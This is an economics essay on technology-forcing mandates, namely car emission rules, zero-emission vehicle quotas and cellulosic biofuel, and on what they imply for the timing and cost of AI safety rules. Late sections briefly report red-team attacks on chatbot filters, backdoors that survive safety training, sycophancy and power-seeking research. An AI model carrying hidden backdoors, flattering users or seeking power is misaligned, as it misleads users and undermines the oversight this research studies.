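Statistical studies estimate how strongly inventors respond to a rule, but they seldom show who made the invention, who resisted it or why the regulator granted a delay. Histories of individual mandates can answer those questions because they trace the order of events and record what each firm said and did. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the mandate. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that clean exhaust technology would have developed more slowly without California's pressure on carmakers. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the technology would have developed without that pressure.

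People also tend to remember the mandates that worked. Equitable Growth (2016), an American research group, calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the country's most famous technology-forcing law. Suppose three mandates in ten succeed, and historians write about all three successes but only one of the seven failures. Three quarters of the published histories would then be about successes. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare emission and safety rules for the same American carmakers and argue that how a government carries out such a mandate strongly affects what firms develop. Three American mandates with very different outcomes allow a similar comparison, though they can't provide a success rate.

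### The 1970 car standards and the catalytic converter

In December 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 models to at least 90% below the levels allowed in 1970. It also set a strict limit on nitrogen oxides for 1976 models. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes the law's chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, who expected industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

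No car then on sale could meet these standards, and Equitable Growth says no existing technology could. But *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) shows that engineers already knew a lot about catalytic converters, which pass hot exhaust over metals such as platinum that help turn the pollutants into harmless gases. Chemical companies were already selling converters for uses such as mining machinery in the 1950s. In 1957 a joint research group of the carmakers called converters the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from car exhaust, but warned that lead in petrol poisoned the catalyst and that nobody should expect converters on cars soon.

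In 1963 California passed a law with a readiness trigger, a clause that brings a rule into force only once adequate or cheap compliance tools exist. New cars would need exhaust controls within a year after the state certified that practical devices were available at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from teams of outside suppliers. In August the carmakers said they could fit their own controls to 1966 models.

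The trigger sped up the carmakers because they could not delay the rule by inventing nothing. It did little for the suppliers, since the carmakers complied by adjusting engines and adding air pumps, which cost no more than converters. Cars went without converters for almost another decade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. In bargaining models, such collusion is a risk of joint research.

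The 1970 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the new standards by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was unavailable. Five companies applied in the spring of 1972, and the EPA refused on thin evidence. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the refusal, noted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits and that none had run for the required 50,000 miles. The EPA had predicted emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would pass the limit of 0.41 if the factor was 1.3 and fail if it was 1.4. Ford's average factor was below one, which implied that its cars would get cleaner with age.

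The court sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973. It doubted the agency's predictions, and it thought that mistakenly refusing a one-year delay would do more harm than mistakenly granting one, because the extra year would add little pollution. The judges also assumed that the EPA would never shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. If the technology failed, the EPA would have to relax the standards at the last minute. That would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead and would already have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that performed worse. Late relief is therefore a greater risk than early relief to a firm that invests early.

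Outside suppliers contradicted the carmakers, their own customers. Engelhard, a precious metals company, announced in 1972 that it had run a converter for 50,000 miles within the 1975 limits. One of Ford's objections was that the test used lead-free petrol that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Engelhard officials said Chrysler dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, while Chrysler said the reasons were economic. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with almost no lead generally available by July 1974. This separate mandate on the fuel industry dealt with a problem that the carmakers' engineers had identified in 1957.

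After new hearings, the EPA granted the one-year delay in April 1973 and gave its reasons in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. Senate, 1973). By then three General Motors test cars had met the 1975 limits after 50,000 miles. The EPA estimated that at least 93% of General Motors' sales could comply, along with 55% of Ford's and none of Chrysler's. Its main worry was now production, because the industry would have to make over ten million converters in the first year without a trial run. Two parts makers shared this worry, even though they would lose business from a delay.

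The EPA therefore set temporary limits strict enough to require converters on all new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the national market, and looser limits elsewhere. This approach resembles the staged scrubber rule, and it kept carmakers from using the delay to stop work.

Converters then spread much faster than the EPA had required, and about 81% of new cars in the 1975 model year had one. General Motors fitted them to all its cars, partly because they let it tune engines for better fuel economy. By one estimate GM had spent $215 million on converters, and it defended the technology when Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the standards at 1974 levels. Bargaining models predict this behavior from a firm that has already invested.

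The converter added about $110 to the price of a car. The National Academy of Sciences (1973) had estimated that meeting the 1975 standards would cost $225 per car per year, largely because cars would burn more fuel. But for General Motors, at least, fuel economy improved compared with its 1974 models. A report for the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, found that car prices did not appear to reflect the full cost of emission controls and that the rules had only a minor effect on total sales.

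Nitrogen oxides took longer to control. A three-way converter can remove them along with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, but only if a sensor and a computer keep the mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called this "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 CARB announced that a Volvo with a three-way converter emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, well below the strictest planned limit of 0.40. Engelhard had supplied the catalyst, and Bosch, a German parts maker, had supplied the sensor and controls. Volvo and Saab, whose costs were rising, wanted a technical advantage in the American market. By 1981 about 69% of new American cars had three-way converters or fuel injection, up from about 5% a year earlier.

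Even this success came late and fell short of the original law. The hydrocarbon limit set in 1970 did not take effect until 1980, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit for 1981 from 0.4 grams to 1.0. There is still some reason to think the mandate mattered. Carmakers had known about converters since the 1950s but adopted them only after the law passed, within five years. According to the National Research Council, European governments required new emission controls only after the controls had succeeded in the United States, so the Swedish and German companies were responding largely to American rules.

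The rush to converters may also have discouraged alternatives. Honda had built an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter, at an estimated extra cost of $70 a year. The National Academy of Sciences feared that once the industry had committed to converters, it would keep making them for years even if an engine like Honda's was better. Krysiak's model predicts this kind of path dependence. But Dexter points out that efficient engines such as Honda's could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without devices that might have severely reduced their performance. The converter may therefore have been the better choice.

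### California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers produced for sale in California in 1998 emit no pollution. The quota was to rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003, according to CARB's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004). Carmakers could in principle choose any technology, but the National Research Council notes that only battery-powered cars qualified at the time. Engineers knew how to build an electric car, but not how to make its battery cheap and light enough to compete with a tank of petrol.

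Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests that the mandate may have led to General Motors' EV1 electric car, but adds that the technology advanced more slowly than regulators had expected. In 1996 CARB dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. In 1998 it let very clean petrol cars count for up to six of the ten percentage points required in 2003.

CARB then upheld the mandate in the announcement *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*, but told its staff to propose changes because it was concerned about cost, demand and the lack of vehicles. In 2001 it required between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles from 2003, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). The state had begun offering rebates of up to $9,000 a vehicle in 2000. Full rebates for all of those vehicles would have cost between $40 million and $139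 million. In October 2001 WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* reported that CARB had halved the 2003 requirement to 2% of sales because batteries were still too expensive and performed poorly. CARB changed the rules again in 2003.

A carmaker watching these decisions could reasonably expect the next deadline to move too, which would weaken its incentive to invest, as models of the commitment problem predict. But that expectation was probably not the main reason for the missed deadline, because no carmaker anywhere was selling a cheap, long-range electric car in 2003, including those with little business in California. By contrast, outside suppliers had repeatedly produced the catalytic converters that carmakers said were unavailable.

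The mandate had more influence later. According to Automotive Fleet, ten other states adopted it, which enlarged the potential market. Tesla, founded in 2003, earned money by selling surplus credits to carmakers that had not made enough clean vehicles. In the third quarter of 2025, just before a federal tax credit expired, zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1% of new car purchases in California, according to the Daily Bruin (2025).

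It is uncertain how much of that growth the 1990 rule caused. Modern electric cars use lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers first sold for portable electronics, and other governments later subsidised electric cars heavily. The mandate probably helped to keep a market and some expertise alive until better batteries arrived. That is a benefit, but it differs from inducing the innovation needed to meet a deadline. The rule's future is also uncertain. CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation* describes a 2025 federal attempt, which CARB considers illegal, to revoke the state's permission to enforce the latest version.

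### The cellulosic biofuel mandate

Most American ethanol is made from maize kernels, but cellulosic biofuel is made from grasses, wood and waste, whose tougher material is harder to turn into fuel. In 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022, about 44% of all the biofuel the law required for that year (Congressional Research Service, *Meeting the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, 2013).

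No company was producing cellulosic biofuel on a commercial scale when the first deadline arrived. Early plans relied on one firm, Cello, to supply 75 million of the first 100 million gallons. *EPA Slashes Cellulosic Biofuel Target* attributes the first large cut in the mandate mainly to delays at Cello. The EPA also cited a lack of investment.

| Year | Gallons in the 2007 law | Gallons the EPA required | Approximate share |
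|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million | 5 million | 5% |
| 2011 | 250 million | 6.6 million | 3% |
| 2012 | 500 million | 8.65 million | 2% |

The EPA had little choice about these cuts. The EPA's *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (2012) explains that the agency must forecast the next year's production and use that figure if it is lower than the volume in the law. The forecasts were often too high. In December 2010, the EPA's *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (2010) said that supplies could be significantly higher in 2012, but they remained tiny. Scientific American's *Biofuels Mandate is Cut Drastically* quotes a refiners' association as saying that companies had made less than 75,000 gallons in one quarter, when the EPA had proposed a target of 17 million gallons for 2014.

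For 2022 the EPA required about 630 million gallons of cellulosic fuel instead of 16 billion. Most of that was methane from landfills and similar sources, which the EPA had decided to count as cellulosic. The mandate therefore created a market mainly for a gas that companies already knew how to collect, and hardly any market for the liquid fuels Congress had in mind.

The law also limited what an inventor could earn. When the EPA lowered the required volume, it had to offer credits that refiners could buy instead of fuel. Suppose petrol costs $2 a gallon and a credit costs $1. A refiner will pay at most $3 for a gallon of cellulosic fuel, so a producer whose costs are $5 gains nothing from the mandate, whether the law requires 100 million gallons or 16 billion. Some producers still wanted high targets. WATTAgNet's *Renewable fuel standard for ethanol in 2011 set at 13.95 billion gallons*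 quotes a plea for ambitious targets to attract the investment needed to finish commercialising the technology. Investors who understood the waiver had reason to look at the price of credits rather than the targets.

### Suppliers, waivers and the distance left to cover

Outside suppliers mattered most in the car industry, where they made it harder for carmakers to delay the rule, as the bargaining models predict. But outside suppliers don't guarantee success. The companies that tried and failed to make cellulosic fuel were also largely separate from the refiners that had to buy it. They would have profited from succeeding, so their failure is poor evidence for the theory that firms withhold inventions to escape a rule. Technical and financial difficulties are a simpler explanation.

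It also seems to matter whether the firms that must comply can do the remaining work themselves. Carmakers could test the converter, redesign engines around it and build it into their cars, even though they had not invented most of it. The main obstacle to electric cars was the battery, in which carmakers had less expertise. Refiners did not have to solve the cellulosic problem at all. A mandate on buyers can still encourage invention, as in the scrubber example, if the buyers will pay enough to cover the inventor's costs.

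The waivers differed in how much they rewarded failure. To get a delay, carmakers had to show that they had tried in good faith, and they still had to fit converters in California. California lowered its electric car quota each time progress was disappointing, and refiners' obligations fell automatically when the EPA expected less output. Refiners had to buy credits only for the volume the EPA set, and would owe nothing if everyone expected no production, so the credits did not work like the fixed charge in the bargaining models.

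Catalytic converters, electric cars and cellulosic fuel all worked in some form when governments adopted the mandates. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that firms can meet with methods already shown to be feasible on an experimental or pilot scale. But a technology can meet that definition and still be far from ready for commercial use. By 1970, engineers had worked on converters for cars for over a decade, and California had certified three as practical and reasonably priced. When their mandates were adopted, electric cars still needed a much better battery, and cellulosic fuel still needed a process that was affordable in a full-sized plant.

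| | Car emission standards | Zero-emission vehicles | Cellulosic biofuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted and first due** | 1970, for 1975 models | 1990, for 1998 models | 2007, for 2010 |
| **State of the technique at adoption** | Converters certified in 1964 but not yet durable enough | Electric cars that ran, with costly and limited batteries | No commercial-scale production |
| **Who had to comply** | Carmakers | Large carmakers | Refiners and other fuel suppliers |
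| **Who did most to develop it** | Catalyst and parts suppliers, alongside carmakers | Battery makers and carmakers | New fuel companies |
| **Relief from the rule** | Delays, at first with strict temporary limits | Repeated cuts and credits for other clean cars | Automatic cuts to expected production |
| **Outcome** | Converters on about 81% of 1975 models, with the full standards late or relaxed | 2003 target missed, 29.1% of purchases in late 2025 | About 2% of the planned volume required in 2012 |
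| **Cost** | About $110 added to the price of a car | Rebates of up to $9,000 a vehicle, plus carmakers' own costs | Credits in place of missing fuel, plus investors' losses |

In these three cases, the mandate worked close to its original schedule only where firms already had a nearly practical technique at a tolerable cost. The car standards also benefited from determined suppliers, capable carmakers and conditional delays, and three cases are too few to show which advantage mattered most. Having a technique that was almost ready probably made the other advantages more effective, since Engelhard could contradict Ford only because Engelhard had a converter to test. California's experience suggests that a mandate can also help a technique that is further from ready, but the regulator may have to wait decades and rely on progress in other industries.

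## The cost of AI safety techniques and the timing of AI rules

If a mandate works best when firms already have a nearly practical technique, an AI regulator needs to know how practical today's safety techniques are. Safety techniques are methods that either make an AI system less likely to cause harm or provide evidence that it is safe. Some became much cheaper in 2025 and 2026, but each has several kinds of cost, and a fall in one may leave the others unchanged.

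A filter that checks a chatbot's conversations, for example, uses extra computing in every conversation and makes the chatbot less useful whenever it blocks a harmless request. Staff have to build and test the filter, and if the developer can't release a new model until they finish, it loses sales. The developer may also have to prove to a regulator that the filter works, which can be expensive even if the filter is not. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate from the nuclear industry that quality-control requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in power plants and 41% of the cost of steel.

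### Filters for dangerous conversations

The AI company Anthropic uses filters called constitutional classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains the filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may discuss. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

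A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported roughly 1% extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, but the earlier and later rates come from different kinds of measurement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive designs more fairly.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
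|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a better filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by only about a third, from 730 to 500 per million requests, while the computing the technique required fell by more than 96%. The last redesign raised refusals slightly in exchange for a large reduction in computing. A regulator who looked only at computing would miss that tradeoff.

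The largest savings came from using the expensive filter less often. Suppose that filter costs 1 unit per conversation and a cheaper one costs a third of a unit. If the cheaper filter screens every conversation and passes 10% to the expensive one, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The final design replaces the cheaper filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot has already produced while writing its reply. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of conversations, so the average cost falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

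The cheaper system also seems to work at least as well. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four, so the apparent improvement could be partly luck.

No law seems to have forced these savings. Anthropic was already working to reduce both costs when it announced the first version, and Cunningham and colleagues write that those costs had limited that version's use. A company that filters its own traffic pays for the computing, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper filter even without a mandate. Some of the savings might have come anyway, because newer models and more efficient software alone made the main filter about three times cheaper, and developers pursue these improvements for many reasons besides safety. Anthropic may also have expected governments to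 require such filters eventually, but it does not give this as a reason for the work.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. The classic example is seL4, an operating system's core, or kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and predicts that AI will fully automate the writing of such proofs within years.

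Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company.

The new proofs establish less than the seL4 proof does, so AI has not repeated the seL4 project 123 times. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The new proofs show only that certain test programs built from the libraries will not crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks, so a library could pass and still give wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the new proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a simplified model of one type of computer.

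Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives a better idea of how much staff time AI can save. AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof into another proof language and proved the translations correct. The models handled 97% alone and finished the rest after people spent about two days on six very hard statements. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken a person three months, or roughly 60 working days, so the models cut the human work by a factor of about 30. This figure excludes the time Theorem spent building the system, and a textbook is tidier than most commercial software.

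Anthropic's stated motive is that software needs stronger protection now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. Again, the stated motive is not regulation. The makers of CT scanners responded similarly when accidents made their customers worry about radiation.

Even when proofs become cheaper, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, that this has become the bottleneck. It is a serious limitation for AI safety. A programmer can specify exactly what it means for a library to stay within its own memory, but nobody can yet specify "gives no useful help to someone building a weapon" precisely enough to prove it about a chatbot. For now, formal verification is more useful for protecting the computers that run or store an AI model than for showing that the model behaves well.

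### Costs that have fallen less

Many safety tests still need people. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that developers rely heavily on human experts to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's filter, about ten months of full-time work for one person. Software agents also can't remove the cost of guards and locks for a data centre.

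Other techniques are still unproven. Developers can replace some of the human feedback used in training with feedback from an AI, but researchers are still working on methods that would let AI systems take charge of aligning their successors, or making them pursue the goals people intend. AI can also help researchers interpret how another model reaches its decisions, but not yet reliably enough to certify that the model is safe. Requiring such certification would therefore be a technology-forcing mandate.

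A hypothetical developer shows how much the remaining costs can matter. It spends $100 million a year on computing to run its chatbot and earns $200 million a year in revenue. Revenue falls in proportion to the requests the chatbot refuses. The developer's testers cost $100 an hour. Testing delays each year's new model by 30 days, and each day of delay loses $1 million in profit. An outside audit costs $2 million.

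| Annual cost | Early filter | Later filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $23.7 million | $1.0 million |
| Lost usefulness | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Staff time for testing | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Delay to release | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Proving compliance | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| **Total** | **$56.0 million** | **$33.3 million** |

The filter's computing cost falls by 96%, but the total cost falls by only about 40%. The developer would now gain far more from faster testing than from a better filter.

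Faster testing does not help either if the law imposes a wait. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that would stop developers from distributing the weights of their most advanced models for six months. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run it. AI progress could even make this wait more expensive. Six months is half the commercial life of a model that stays competitive for a year, but three quarters if rivals overtake it in eight months.

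### Automatability triggers

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, propose an automatability trigger to avoid imposing costs too soon. Under this trigger, a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. It is a type of readiness trigger, like the one California used for exhaust controls in 1963.

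Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and would give substantial help to an untrained person trying to engineer a pathogen. "Substantial" means raising the chance of success by 50%, or halving the cost, compared with using the internet alone. A large company could afford the experts needed to test for this, but a small one might not. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system exists that

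- can tell whether the bill covers a given model,
- wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models that are not covered and misses no more than 1% of those that are,
- is available to every regulated firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per test, and
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer the numbers only as illustrations, but the numbers show how hard it is to satisfy such a clause. Suppose 1,000 models cost enough to fall under the bill and ten of them are dangerous. A tool that just meets the standard would correctly flag about ten models and wrongly flag about ten others, so about half its flags would be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable if experts then examine the flagged models.

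The limit on missed models is harder to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to test it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss. There may never be that many, and nobody should create them for this purpose. The clause leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so the Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but firms could then dispute the decision. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that defining and measuring how much AI reduces costs would be difficult.

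They also argue that the trigger would speed up the invention of compliance tools, because developers would know a market was coming. As in the bargaining models, this induced innovation would depend on outside inventors, because a company that would have to obey the export rule has little reason to build the tool that triggers it.

The price limit could leave even outside inventors with too small a reward. If regulated firms needed 500 tests a year, a company that supplied all of them at $10,000 each would earn $5 million a year. A tool that cost $30 million to develop would take at least six years to pay for itself. A tool that missed 2% of dangerous models would earn nothing from the law, although it might be much better than no test. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest extra support for inventors, including subsidised computing and advance market commitments, in which a government or charity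 promises to buy a product that meets a set standard.

Approved tools could also reduce the cost of proving compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might less often inspect firms that use the tools properly, or presume that those firms are complying unless someone shows otherwise. They warn that this could let a few suppliers charge high prices, so a regulator might want several approved tools before offering such benefits.

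The main risk, which O'Keefe and Frazier concede, is that dangerous models arrive before the tools, so the trigger acts too late. If a model that could help create a pathogen appears in 2028 and the automated test in 2030, the export rule would be suspended for the two years in between. The delay would apply even to the largest developers, which can afford human experts. O'Keefe and Frazier conclude that the value of a trigger depends on whether policymakers are more worried about regulating too early or too late.

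### The European Union's postponement

The European Union came close to adopting a readiness trigger for AI. Its AI Act of 2024 places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people from biometric data or control the safety of a medical device. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act relies on technical standards to turn its general requirements into specific steps for companies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

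The standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only once standards and other compliance tools were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped this condition and set fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the new timetable.

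| Duty | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities as the reason for the postponement, because they had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The problem was therefore mostly the cost of proving compliance, which cheaper safety techniques would not have solved. The standards were also not ready in time, despite the deadline in the 2024 law. A standards body that finishes early earns no reward similar to the extra sales a manufacturer can make by finishing a cheaper scrubber before its rivals.

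A trigger tied to standards would also have given companies some influence over the date, because their employees help to write European standards. Fixed dates remove that influence and may be more credible, though the European Union has just shown that it can move them. Under the regulation, the Commission should have the support ready in time, but the duties will apply even if it does not.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, which was very late for companies that had prepared. The American court that reviewed the 1975 car standards worried about this kind of late relief.

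The regulation also gives companies a reason to launch products before the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first AI-based medical device in July 2028 could keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, while a rival that launches in September would have to comply. The exemption could also discourage safety improvements that would change the design enough to end it. The exemption may have less effect on software that companies update often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

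Lawmakers set a much earlier deadline for one harm. The same regulation bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, less than five months after its adoption. A general image generator is still legal if its provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" steps to prevent such images, and whether the steps meet that standard depends partly on the state of the art. Image filters already exist, so this mandate requires less invention than many of the high-risk duties. But the required level of protection can rise as filters improve. A company that invents a better filter may force its rivals to improve theirs, which could encourage invention if the company can sell its filter to them.

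### American thresholds

American lawmakers have mostly tried to control compliance costs by choosing which developers to regulate. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden used the same figure. O'Keefe and Frazier estimate that this much computing cost about $100 million in 2023, so any company that could afford it could probably also afford to comply. Neither measure contains an automatability trigger, which O'Keefe and Frazier present as a new idea.

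A threshold of this kind can act as an unplanned phase-in. If the price of computing halves every two years, training that cost $100 million in 2023 costs $25 million in 2027. The rule then reaches smaller companies, whether or not compliance has become cheaper. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with this by covering a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the cost threshold would have stayed at $100 million, adjusted for inflation.

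Neither threshold limits what a regulated company must spend on compliance. The amount of computing used in training is also becoming a less reliable guide to which models are dangerous. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain abilities without a matching increase in training. A developer could stay below the computing threshold with a model as capable as those the rule was meant to cover.

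## What the models predict for AI before and after safety techniques are cheap

Economists built most of these models to study pollution. To apply them to AI, a regulator has to decide what corresponds to coal, wind power and scrubbers.

| In the models | Closest match in AI | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty and clean technologies | Riskier and safer designs | Many safety techniques are additions to a risky design, like a scrubber on a coal-fired station |
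| A fixed number of scientists | Researchers and their computers | AI systems do some of the research, so the supply can grow |
| A patent | A head start over rivals | Rivals can quickly copy a published technique |
| Learning by doing | Experience with released products | Developers also learn a lot from tests before release |
| A firm that withholds an invention to escape a rule | A large developer that would have to comply | Developers often want the technique anyway, and outside companies invent some |
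| Harm from another tonne of pollution | Expected harm from releasing a system | Nobody knows the size of the worst harms, and some may be irreversible |

The match between clean technology and safer AI matters most, because the growth models give opposite advice for substitutes and complements.

### When safer and riskier designs are substitutes

Suppose a retailer can hand its supply chain to an AI agent that plans months ahead and signs contracts with little supervision, or use a system that only suggests orders for a manager to approve. The two systems do the same job, so they are substitutes. If the autonomous agent is more advanced, path dependence keeps research focused on it, so an early rule favouring supervised systems would cost less than a late one. The government might be able to drop the rule once supervised systems caught up.

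AI companies may have little commercial reason to correct this themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) discusses research on stopping AI systems from seeking power. Some versions of this research could make a system less valuable, because customers want it to pursue goals persistently. The danger is also mostly in the future, so working on it now does little for a company's reputation.

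Privacy law provides some evidence that a rule can redirect AI research. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorts AI methods by how much data they need and studies patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Over the 2010s, inventors moved from methods that need little data to methods that need a lot. After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation tightened the rules on personal data, applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones.

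The growth models predict this shift when a government makes the leading technology more expensive to use. But the regulation also appears to have reduced total AI patenting in the European Union and strengthened established companies. The growth models can't produce a drop in total patenting because they assume a fixed number of scientists. A safety rule might likewise reduce total research as well as redirect it.

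The growth models probably overestimate how fast a safer design falls behind in AI, because a better underlying AI model can improve both the autonomous agent and the supervised system. Delay is therefore likely to be less harmful in AI, unless the two designs need very different research.

### When safety and capability are complements

Customers may instead need safety and capability together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot answers questions about cancelling bookings. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. A more capable chatbot serves more customers, so the agency gains more from reducing its error rate, and safety research becomes more profitable.

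Tsoy models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses. The businesses tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the gain.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, and weak rules don't backfire as they do in Laufer and colleagues' model. Very strict rules can reduce profits enough to drive the developer out of the market. However, Tsoy considers only ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. A travel agency loses business when its chatbot gives bad advice, but gains nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Complementarity is therefore a better description of failures that hurt customers than of failures that hurt other people.

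Some measures of safety improve without special effort. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many standard safety tests rise with general capability. This could mean that more capable models are safer, or that the tests mostly measure capability.

Research on robots supports the less encouraging explanation. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) finds that larger models write more plans that a robot can carry out and more plans that are safe. The larger models look safer mainly because more of their plans work. When the share of workable plans rises by 10 percentage points, the share of safe plans rises by only about 4.5, and a separate measure of safety awareness rises by only 1.7.

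Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures how much effort it takes to keep a particular failure below a fixed level as models grow. The formula is

effort = a × (model size)^α,

where a and α are constants for each kind of failure. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Failure | Estimated α | Effort needed for a model ten times larger |
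|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Successful attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.89 (inconclusive) | 7.8 times |

These results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems. For false answers and risky preferences, α also rises towards 1 among the larger models. Researchers could easily remove a "backdoor", which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, if they knew the trigger. Otherwise the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes tested.

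Canale also proves that the failure with the highest α eventually dominates the total effort. If two failures each take one unit of effort today, one with an α of 0.5 and the other with an α of 1.2, they take 10 and 251 units for a model 100 times larger. Using the average α of 0.85 for both would predict a total of about 100 units instead of 261. A regulator who looks at average progress could miss the failure that most needs a rule.

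None of these studies measures the elasticity of substitution, but they suggest that no single value applies to all of AI safety. Developers will probably work on reducing bad advice without a mandate, because customers notice it. They have much less reason to work on hidden failures and harm to people who aren't their customers, and an early mandate could make the most difference there.

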